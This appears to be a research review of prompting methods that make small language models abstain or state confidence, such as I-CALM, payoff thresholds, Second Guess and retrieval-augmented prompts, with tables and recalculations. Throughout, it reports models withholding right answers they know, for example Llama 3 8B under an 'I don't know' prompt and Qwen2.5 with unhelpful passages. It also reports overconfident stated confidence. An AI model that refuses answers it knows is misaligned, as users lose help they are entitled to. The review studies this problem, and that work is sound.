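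None of these studies tests the idea directly. A direct test would ask models of several sizes from one family questions they almost never get wrong, such as the capital of France, with and without permission to abstain. A model with a high threshold for answering should still answer these. If it declined them as often as obscure ones, its abstentions would depend on the wording of the prompt rather than its confidence. Replacing "I don't know" with an arbitrary word such as "pass" would show whether the phrase itself matters.

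## Does confidence-aware prompting bring back the withheld answers?

Llama 3 8B withholds nearly every right answer it has on PopQA when a prompt only lets it say "I don't know". I-CALM, a longer prompt that Zong and colleagues designed, gets it to give most of those answers again. But Llama gives even more right answers when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining, so I-CALM mainly reverses the effect of the shorter prompt.

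### What the prompt contains

I-CALM combines stated confidence, announced payoffs and a short list of principles. The user's message begins with the payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It then asks for the model's confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. A separate system message, which sets rules for the whole conversation, lists five norms:

- tell the truth
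- treat all topics with respect and humility
- make no assumptions without evidence
- take responsibility for your words and their consequences
- honor reason, clarity and understanding.

The permission to abstain is the same as in the shorter prompt, and so is the guess that must follow "I don't know".

The prompt doesn't include a confidence threshold, so the model has to work one out from the payoffs. The reply format also puts the answer before the confidence, so the model has already answered or written "I don't know" by the time it writes a number.

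### The threshold the payoffs imply

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, R the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and γ the reward for abstaining. The expected payoffs are

answering: p × R − (1 − p) × β

abstaining: γ

Answering pays more when

p > (γ + β) / (R + β)

With I-CALM's payoffs, the threshold for answering is (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.7. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, more than the 0.4 for abstaining. At 60%, it earns only 0.2, so the model should abstain.

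### Llama's answers per 1,000 questions

Zong and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions of the prompt. One asks for confidence and gives only the scores for right and wrong answers, and the other adds the 0.4 points for abstaining. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates for Llama 3 8B on PopQA.

| Prompt | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
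|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 305 | 658 | 1 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 2 | 0 | 300 |
| + confidence, payoffs of 1 and −1 | 288 | 643 | 3 |
| + 0.4 points for abstaining | 271 | 504 | 16 |
| + norms (full I-CALM) | 217 | 230 | 53 |

Llama answers 93% of the questions in the third row, up from 0.2% in the second, although it has the same permission to abstain in both. Permission to say "I don't know" therefore doesn't always make it withhold nearly every answer. The reward for abstaining and the norms then make it withhold more answers.

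Compared with the plain prompt, full I-CALM loses 88 right answers and avoids 428 wrong ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Only 53 of the 88 lost answers appear in the table as withheld. The rest are missing because Llama had fewer right answers to give or withhold with I-CALM, about 270 per 1,000 questions compared with 306 with the plain prompt. The correct-answer retention (CAR) of 80.5% therefore slightly understates the loss. Llama gave about 71% as many right answers with I-CALM as with the plain prompt.

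The answers Llama still withholds are mostly worth withholding. Fewer than one in ten of those guesses were right, compared with roughly three in ten under the shorter prompt. The answers it gives are the larger problem, because only 48.5% of them are right, well below the 70% at which answering starts to pay. Under the announced payoffs, Llama earned

217 − 230 + 0.4 × 553 = 208 points per 1,000 questions

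It would have scored 400 by never answering. GPT-5 mini scored about 338 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 370, so they would also have done better by never answering. By the prompt's scoring, all three models answer too often, even though they withhold some right answers. But the scoring is meant to change the model's behavior, and a right answer may be worth more to a user than the points it receives.

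### Results for other models and question sets

On PopQA, GPT-5 mini also gave more right answers with I-CALM than with the shorter prompt, but Gemini barely changed.

| Model | Right / wrong per 1,000, "I don't know" allowed | Right / wrong per 1,000, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 / 0 | 217 / 230 |
| GPT-5 mini | 226 / 64 | 364 / 200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 474 / 230 | 479 / 227 |

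About half of the answers GPT-5 mini regained were right (138 right, 136 wrong). With the plain prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, it gave more than 450 right answers and more than 500 wrong ones, so this model too answers more cautiously with I-CALM than with the plain prompt.

The Gemini result shows a weakness in abstention informedness (J), the measure of how well abstentions target errors. A prompt can raise J by making the model's withheld guesses worse, even if the answers the model gives are no better. J rose from 0.306 with the shorter prompt to 0.380 with I-CALM, but a user would have received almost the same numbers of right and wrong answers with either prompt. J rose because fewer of the withheld guesses were right, about 66 per 1,000 questions with I-CALM compared with 93 with the shorter prompt.

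Zong and colleagues tested five models (the three above, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 4B) on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, J rose when they added the reward for abstaining and rose again when they added the norms. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, where adding the norms caught more errors but lowered CAR from 83% to 67%, and J fell from 0.181 to 0.120. Because these comparisons start from the version that already includes confidence and payoffs, they show that the later additions improve targeting but don't show that the model gives more right answers.

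Qwen3 4B, the smallest of the five, improved less than Llama on PopQA, with its J rising from 0.170 to 0.285. With full I-CALM it answered about half of the questions, and 70.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 78% with the plain prompt. It also withheld more than a quarter of its right answers.

On SimpleQA Verified, Llama answered none of the questions with the shorter prompt and 47.6% of them with I-CALM. Per 1,000 questions, I-CALM added about 44 right answers and 432 wrong ones. Llama can answer so few of these questions correctly that no rule for deciding when to answer could make it very useful.

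TriviaQA is easier, and with I-CALM all five models answered at least 83.5% of its questions and kept at least 92.8% of their right answers. Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 43.4% with the plain prompt to 28.0% with I-CALM. Abstention explains little of that drop, because nearly all of it came with the first intermediate prompt, when Llama still answered 99.5% of the questions. The confidence request may have led to better answers, or to shorter ones that the scoring program could match more easily.

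With the norms added, GPT-5 mini lost more right answers on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. Its CAR fell by 13 percentage points on the third of PopQA with the least-viewed answers, and by 9 points on the most-viewed third. The norms also caught more errors on the obscure questions.

Zong and colleagues did not test long answers, where a model might know some of the facts and not others.

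### Which part brings the answers back?

The researchers removed one part of I-CALM at a time and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Version | Coverage | Wrong, of those answered | J | Right answers per 1,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 0.56 | 36% | 0.44 | 360 |
| Without payoffs | 0.76 | 43% | 0.33 | 430 |
| Without norms | 0.68 | 42% | 0.38 | 400 |
| Without stated confidence | 0.25 | 26% | 0.30 | 185 |

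The request for confidence is the only part of the prompt that makes GPT-5 mini answer more questions. Without it, coverage is slightly lower than with the shorter prompt (0.25 compared with 0.29). The payoffs and norms both make the model withhold more answers. The researchers did not report the same test for Llama, which gave more answers again when the confidence request and the first payoffs were added together.

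Zong and colleagues suggest that stating confidence gives the model a self-assessment it can use to avoid abstaining too much. But the model writes the number after it has answered or abstained, so the number cannot have guided that decision. The instruction to give a number may still affect the decision. Or the effect may come from the layout, since a template with a line for confidence after the answer could make the model more likely to fill in both. Testing a prompt that asks for the number first, and another that replaces it with an irrelevant field, would help to separate these explanations.

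Llama also doesn't seem to use its stated confidence to decide when to answer. On the answers it gave with I-CALM, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.497. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean stated confidence was about 98%, for answers that were right less than half the time. The same calculation gives about 98% for the version without norms, even though the norms made Llama withhold many more wrong answers. Including the guesses, its ECE was still 0.446.

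GPT-5 mini's confidence scores look more informative. Its right answers mostly came with confidence of 0.8 to 1.0, while its withheld guesses clustered around 0.3 and were mostly wrong. Some of that difference may come from the decision to withhold, because a model that has just written "I don't know" is unlikely to give its guess a 90% chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 on SimpleQA. Whether the model answered or abstained had a large effect on its reported confidence (0.351 on a scale from 0 to 1), while whether it was right had almost none (0.002). Low confidence in a withheld guess is therefore weak evidence that the model withheld it because of doubt.

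The norms seem to work partly as a general instruction to be cautious. With no norms, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Any single norm lowered this to between 36.5% and 39.5%, and all five together lowered it to 35.5%. Even the instruction to treat topics with respect and humility, which doesn't mention evidence, lowered it to 37.9%. The researchers argue that different norms have different effects, but they did not compare the norms with neutral text of similar length.

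### I-CALM against a simple confidence threshold

A developer could use software, rather than the model, to decide which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asks for confidence but has no payoffs or norms. They ranked all the candidate answers, including guesses, by stated confidence and kept the highest-ranked ones until coverage matched I-CALM's.

For Llama on PopQA, thresholding stated confidence gave about 192 right answers per 1,000 questions, 25 fewer than I-CALM at the same coverage. Thresholding token probability gave about 177. I-CALM's advantage looks larger by J (0.490 compared with 0.275 for stated confidence), partly because its guesses were worse.

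I-CALM helps most where stated confidence is least useful. Gemini's gain was small, at about 6 right answers per 1,000. GPT-5 mini did slightly better with thresholding than with I-CALM on PopQA, and clearly better on SimpleQA Verified, where its J was 0.225 with thresholding and 0.108 with I-CALM. The average gain in J on PopQA across the three models, 28.7%, combines gains of about 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini with a loss of about 8% for GPT-5 mini.

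The researchers also applied a threshold to the confidence GPT-5 mini stated under I-CALM and the two intermediate versions. They used a fifth of PopQA to choose a cutoff that should, with 95% certainty, keep the share of wrong answers below a target. With a target of 30%, the system could answer 43 or 44% of the remaining questions, whichever version of the prompt it used. So if software decides which answers to give, adding the reward and the norms to the prompt barely increases the share of questions answered at that level of risk. With a target of 10%, no cutoff met the requirement, and the system had to reject every answer.

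### Do models calculate with the payoffs?

A model that used the formula above would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the threshold from 60% to 90%, but GPT-5 mini's coverage with full I-CALM rose slightly, from 58.9% to 60.5%. With no penalty and a reward of 0.2, the threshold is 20%, yet coverage was only 66.0%.

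Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so coverage should stay the same. But when the researchers multiplied them by 10, 100 and 1,000, coverage ranged from 50.9% to 58.3%, compared with 56.4% for the original payoffs. It moved about as much as it did under payoff changes that should have had a large effect.

They also tried extreme payoffs. The coverage figures in the second and fourth rows below follow from the other rates they report.

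| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | GPT-5 mini's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | about 43% |

The first row of the paper's table lists 56% coverage, but the row's other figures match the version without norms, which answered 69% of questions.

With a penalty of 100, 42.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. It would lose an average of about 29 points per question, whereas always abstaining would earn 0.4. The model states a wide range of confidence levels, so a threshold of 99.4% should have ruled out many of its answers. It did respond to a 40-point reward for abstaining, but it still answered about 43% of the questions even though no answer could earn more than 1 point.

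GPT-5 mini thus seems to react more to the mention of a reward for abstaining than to its size. Without norms, introducing a reward of 0.2 cut coverage from 85% to 69%, while raising the reward to 0.8 cut coverage by only another 4 points. The payoffs work more as a hint that abstaining is acceptable than as values the model uses to calculate when to answer, so a developer can't rely on them to set a particular level of risk.

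In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less. They gave abstaining 0 points and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. The ten models, including GPT-5 mini and the small open-weight Gemma 3n E4B, still answered almost every question. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

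Applying the threshold outside the model helped much more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for penalty size, from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 or more, and Gemma's from −0.86 to −0.30. Both would still have scored higher by never answering, because their stated confidence was too high.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports an independent test of twelve versions of four smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below t, and gave t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With these scores, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. Unlike in I-CALM, the models did not have to state their confidence with each answer, and the prompts contained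 no norms.

Abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although it should have increased. Adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. Even with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point.

When Moon added the confidence-aware line to the prompt and set t at 0.5, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. It got 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. This resembles Llama's collapse under the "I don't know" prompt, so the problem isn't confined to one model or one prompt.

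The models' decisions were also inconsistent. Without the extra line, they answered some questions at a higher threshold after declining them at a lower one, or switched back and forth. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. A model that followed the threshold and had a fixed confidence in each answer could not do this.

The models might have ignored the threshold t because they judged their own accuracy poorly, so Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right. The prompt showed a model its answer and this probability, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect on the choice and 1 means the model follows the rule exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Some of them may have trusted their own judgment of the answer over the stated probability. The average rose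 to 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of showing the model's answer.

Two 14-billion-parameter models did better when they saw their own answers, with Qwen3 14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to answer the questions themselves and could write "I abstain", raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. The models could partly apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt, but hardly applied it when they had to judge the probability themselves.

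## What do other prompts do to a small model's confidence?

Researchers designed most confidence prompts to correct overconfidence, so the prompts that work usually lower the confidence a model states. This helps a small model on hard questions, but it can push the model's confidence below its accuracy on questions that are easy for it. Unlike I-CALM, most of these prompts change only the model's stated confidence, not its answers.

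### Asking for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is an influential study of asking chat models to state their confidence. Its basic prompt requests a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". The study tested this prompt on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, none of which is a small model. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than a confidence score based on how often the model repeated its answer across ten attempts, though less consistently for Llama.

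Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often reduced the error further. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the top guess. These values are best compared only with each other, because the paper describes averaging squared differences between confidence and accuracy, while ECE usually averages absolute differences.

| Model | Question set | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
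|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | SciQ | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| Llama 2 70B | SciQ | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| ChatGPT | TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 |
| Llama 2 70B | TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.340 | 0.231 |
| ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 70B | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.069 |

The idea of asking for several guesses comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Listing more guesses may also lower confidence in the first one simply because the probabilities of competing guesses should not add up to more than 100%.

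On TriviaQA, asking for four guesses instead of two slightly increased the error for all five models. This would happen if confidence in the top guess had fallen below accuracy, but the tables do not show the direction of the error.

### Writing out facts first

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a prompt that asks the model for relevant facts, then their sources, then its reasoning, and finally an answer. ECE fell by 23.5% in the main tests, which used one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

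That result does not cover stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues left the model's written confidence numbers out of the main comparison because those numbers had the highest ECE. They averaged the results for token probability and P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. When the model added a caveat, such as a remark that the evidence was insufficient, its confidence was 13.2% lower on average.

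The other multi-step prompts in the study, such as asking the model to reason step by step, made it more overconfident overall than a plain question did. Prompts can therefore raise confidence, but this is useful only if they raise it on correct answers.

### Estimating a score before answering

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, which Xu and colleagues published in July 2025, separates estimating confidence from answering. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks it to estimate, without answering them, how many it can answer correctly. Another prompt collects the answers. The researchers suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it.

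They tried this on two small models as well as larger ones. These are the results for expert-level physics questions, with four options each.

| Prompt | Gemma 2 9B confidence | Gemma 2 9B accuracy | Llama 3 8B confidence | Llama 3 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with its confidence | 99.0% | 34.4% | 82.1% | 32.2% |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 91.9% | 30.6% | 71.2% | 28.3% |
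| Ten answers, then an estimated score | 92.8% | 36.7% | 81.1% | 34.4% |
| Estimated score without answering | 71.7% | 34.4% | 53.3% | 33.9% |

Asking for several guesses, which had helped ChatGPT a lot on SciQ, reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by only 3 points for Gemma and 7 for Llama. Asking the models to estimate the score without answering reduced the gap from 65 to 37 points for Gemma and from 50 to 19 for Llama, but both were still overconfident.

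An estimated score also can't show which of the ten answers to trust. It might help a developer decide whether a model suits a subject, but an app that has to accept or reject each answer needs a separate number for each one.

The method can overcorrect on easy questions. With the ordinary confidence prompt, Llama 3 70B got 90.0% of college biology questions right and had an ECE of 1.4 points. When it estimated its score without answering, its accuracy didn't change, but its ECE rose to 17.1 points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, a model with 90% accuracy can have at most 10 points of overconfidence, so at least 7 of the 17.1 points must be underconfidence. The same calculation for Claude 3 Sonnet gives at least 6 points.

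GPT-4o, by contrast, was still slightly overconfident on college biology, where it estimated 97.1% and got 95.0% right. Xu and colleagues warn that their method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Models tend to rate an answer more highly when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. To correct overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (Findings of ACL, July 2026) suggest copying the question and the model's answer into a new user message, then asking how confident the model is that "the answer", rather than "your answer", is correct. This takes one extra query and no training.

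The table shows how the change affected ECE on MMLU for the three small models in the study. The models gave their confidence either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high".

| Model | Percentage, model's turn | Percentage, user's turn | Phrase, model's turn | Phrase, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
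| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

These errors are large partly because the models rated all four options of each question, three of which were wrong. A consistent model's four ratings would total 100%. Across the six models in the study, the totals averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Moving the answers to the user's turn lowered these averages to between 135% and 243%, so confidence was still too high on average.

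The change lowered confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not help a model whose confidence in right answers is already too low.

### Changing the scale

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results also show how much a small model's apparent confidence depends on the scale it uses to report it. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered Qwen3 4B's mean confidence by 42 points when the model rated its confidence with phrases, about twice as much as when it gave percentages.

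Some of the difference may come from how researchers turn phrases into numbers. This study spaced its seven phrases evenly, so "high" counted as 83% and "very high" as 100%. A model that chooses "high" may not have estimated an 83% chance of being right.

Tian and colleagues based the values of their phrases on a survey of 123 people. For Llama 2 70B, using phrases instead of numbers improved calibration on SciQ, where ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.071, but worsened it on TriviaQA, where ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.179.

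Switching from a decimal to a percentage can matter too, as it seemed to for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU-Pro.

### When does a correction go too far?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report a signed gap for the answers a model would choose itself. But their figures do show whether moving an answer to the user's turn increased underconfidence. Let O be the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence is above accuracy, and U the part from bins where it is below. Then

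ECE = O + U

signed gap = O − U

The two versions of the prompt contain the same answers, so accuracy doesn't change and the signed gap falls by as much as mean confidence does. It follows that

increase in U = (fall in mean confidence − fall in ECE) / 2

If a prompt lowers ECE by as much as it lowers confidence, it has removed only overconfidence, but if ECE falls by less, some of the reduction has added underconfidence. The table makes this comparison for the confidence percentages that Llama 3.1 8B gave.

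| Question set | Fall in mean confidence (points) | Fall in ECE (points) | Increase in underconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | 8.1 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| MMLU without options | 29.6 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.3 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

On TruthfulQA, the change removed about 12 points of overconfidence but added about 8 points of underconfidence. For Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, underconfidence changed by less than 1 point on all three sets. The harm therefore depends on both the model and the questions, and ECE can fall even when underconfidence rises.

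None of these question sets is especially easy for a small model. SciQ is easier, and Llama 3.1 8B was only about 3 points overconfident on it in Michael and colleagues' tests. If presenting the answer as the user's lowered the model's confidence by 8 points on SciQ, as it did on MMLU, the model would become about 5 points underconfident. Claude 3 Haiku was already about 10 points underconfident on SciQ, so any reduction would make its confidence less accurate.

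Developers could check for this by reporting mean confidence minus accuracy separately for easy and hard questions. Tian and colleagues' tables and the 23.5% improvement from Fact-and-Reflection can't be used for that check, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Xu and colleagues report mean confidence and accuracy by subject, and their results clearly show that the small models are overconfident in expert physics.

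### Asking twice

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) decides when to abstain without using confidence scores. The method asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time. If the model chooses the same answer both times, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The experiment tested Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of four sets. The sets were CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; QASC, which requires combining science facts; SuperGPQA, which contains graduate-level questions; and MMLU-Pro. The table adds up the four models' results. The last column gives abstention informedness (J), which reaches 1 only if a system withholds every wrong answer and no right ones.

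| Question set | Right at first | Right but withheld | Wrong at first | Wrong and withheld | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 314 | 24 | 86 | 32 | 0.30 |
| QASC | 275 | 25 | 125 | 41 | 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 216 | 38 | 184 | 101 | 0.37 |
| SuperGPQA | 151 | 62 | 249 | 148 | 0.18 |
| All four | 956 | 149 | 644 | 322 | 0.34 |

Second Guess withheld half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Of the remaining answers, 71% were right, compared with 60% when the models answered every question.

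The method was less useful on easy questions. On CommonsenseQA, 43% of the answers it withheld were right, compared with 27% on MMLU-Pro. For Qwen3 4B, the most accurate model on CommonsenseQA, it withheld three right answers and three wrong ones. Each model was tested on only 100 questions from each set, so results this small are uncertain.

The models chose "I don't know" on only 32 of the 1,600 questions. The other 439 abstentions happened because the model switched to a different ordinary option. The extra option therefore seems to work mainly by disturbing the model's choice rather than by letting it express doubt. The study did not test whether another small change, such as reordering the options, would work as well. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana et al., 2026) also found that unstable answers are more likely to be wrong.

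Second Guess compares well with self-evaluation, in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, both methods caught just under 70 of 155 wrong answers, but self-evaluation withheld about 63 of 245 right answers and Second Guess withheld 30. The paper's summary understates this advantage. It compares the methods by "composite risk", the share of questions on which the system gives a wrong answer or withholds a right one. It reports that Second Guess lowers this risk by 10.8 percentage points and self-evaluation by 7.7, but the second figure appears to leave out the right answers that self-evaluation withheld. Including them reduces self-evaluation's improvement to about 2 points.

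Second Guess can only withhold answers, so it can't correct over-abstention. Its tests also cover only multiple-choice questions, and open questions have no list of options where a developer could add "I don't know".

### Warning about wrong answers

A prompt can also describe the penalty for a mistake. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a right answer earns 4 points, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.5, 1 or 2. By the formula used for I-CALM's payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence exceeds 11%, 20% or 33%, so even the largest penalty gives a fairly unsure model a reason to guess. The test removes the right option from each question, so the model should abstain only if it notices that none of the remaining options is right. In Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

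*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a much harsher warning with 11 frontier models, in what it calls a "penalty-blind" prompting study. Its prompt deducts up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and at that maximum, guessing is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. For small models, a blog post by a developer, Grandon's *Why Telling an LLM to Be Careful Doesn't Work*, reports that three Gemma models never abstained under a 99-point penalty, but the test was small.

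Moon's tests provide stronger evidence on small models. All the rules in the table that include a threshold set it at 75%.

| Wording | Mean abstention rate |
|---|---|
| No rule about abstaining | 4% |
| Scoring rule with a threshold | 20% |
| Same rule as point penalties | 24% |
| First paraphrase of the rule | 35% |
| Second paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| Rule plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |
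| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| No rule, but reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| Rule, and reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Prompts that stated a penalty made these models abstain more often than prompts with no rule. But abstention rates differed by 25 percentage points between two paraphrases of the same rule, and simply telling the models they could abstain had a larger effect than the penalties.

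When the models had to answer every question, they got about 48 of every 100 right. With the last prompt in the table, which had the highest abstention rate, they answered about 9 and got about 8 right. They lost roughly 40 right answers per 100 questions but also avoided nearly all of their wrong answers, which might justify the loss where mistakes are very harmful.

Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to wording. At the 75% threshold, adding the "I abstain" line raised abstention from 6% to 91% for Qwen3 8B and from 17% to 66% for Qwen3 14B. For OLMo 2, abstention rose from 6% to 94% in the 7B version and from 36% to 98% in the 32B version. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B was also sensitive to wording. When the threshold was 100%, only 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction to abstain below a given confidence made the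 model abstain on more than 80% of the questions.

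## Do supplied documents make a small model surer or more hesitant?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers using both the passages and what it learned in training, so its confidence depends on its assessment of whether each contains the answer. Useful passages might lead a model such as Llama 3 8B, which withheld nearly every answer on PopQA when it had no documents, to answer more often. But useless passages might make a model withhold an answer it would otherwise have given.

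### When the documents contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer. People judged the documents for 115 questions by this definition and found them sufficient for 54.8% of the questions. The table shows how five models did.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
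|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

With sufficient documents, Gemma made the most errors but abstained less often than GPT-4o or Claude. The abstention counts are small, with two for Gemma and seven for Claude. The paper's summary says that smaller models "hallucinate or abstain often, even with sufficient context", but for Gemma the table supports only the part about errors. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the paper's researchers, repeat the claim in their blog post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*.

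At 27 billion parameters, Gemma is also larger than most small models. Joren and colleagues tested two smaller ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts. When given documents, Llama abstained on 53.6% of the MuSiQue questions and Mistral on 11.8%. The results don't separate questions with sufficient documents from those without. Since 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions had insufficient documents, all of Llama's abstentions could have been on those questions.

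Llama probably did lose some right answers by abstaining, though. It answered 19.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 28.8% for Mistral, and 36.8% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 46.6%. If Llama can use the passages as well as Mistral can, it lost 9 or 10 right answers per 100 questions by abstaining. As in the closed-book tests, two models of similar size abstained at very different rates.

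Documents usually made models abstain less. On MuSiQue, Llama's abstention rate fell from 76.4% without documents to about 53% with them. Right answers rose by about 17 points and wrong answers by about 6. The effect is more harmful when the documents are insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient documents, which may be harder, so the documents may not have caused the whole increase.

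The large models still got 35 to 62% of questions right when the documents were insufficient, so a system that always abstained in those cases would lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead predicted errors by combining the model's confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient. For Gemma on HotpotQA, this improved accuracy by more than 10% when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. On MuSiQue, the label added nothing for Gemma. The labels came from a separate model with 24 billion parameters, which would substantially increase the computing needs of a system built around a small model.

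### When none of the passages helps

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026) tests what happens when a model knows the answer but the search finds nothing useful. The researchers first asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B short factual questions repeatedly, without documents, to find out which answers each model knew. They then added ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it.

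Without documents, Qwen refused none of the questions it knew. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 35.5% of these questions and answered another 50.0% wrongly. It answered about 15% correctly, down from 78% without documents. On another measure in the paper, the fall was from 58% to 19%. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, Qwen refused no questions.

Qwen's refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could answer the questions on its own. The published rates imply that it refused about 37% of the questions it could not answer on its own, and that its abstention informedness (J) was only about 0.02. Its refusals may have depended on whether the passages seemed to contain the answer, rather than on whether it could answer without them.

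To measure calibration, the study uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. The researchers mainly measured confidence by how often 16 repeated answers agreed. With this method, Llama scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten unhelpful passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. Some of the improvement with a helpful passage comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is always right and always consistent scores 0.

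With one helpful passage, the models were underconfident on most types of question, because their answers agreed with one another less often than they were right. With only unhelpful passages, the models were strongly overconfident. These results cover only the questions the models answered.

The researchers then trained Qwen in several ways. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions it got wrong, used no documents. The other methods included passages in the training examples. In the table, "known questions refused" is the over-refusal rate, and overall accuracy counts both right answers and refusals of questions Qwen did not know.

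| Training | Known questions refused, no documents | Known questions refused, ten unhelpful passages | Overall accuracy, ten unhelpful passages | Overall accuracy, one helpful and nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
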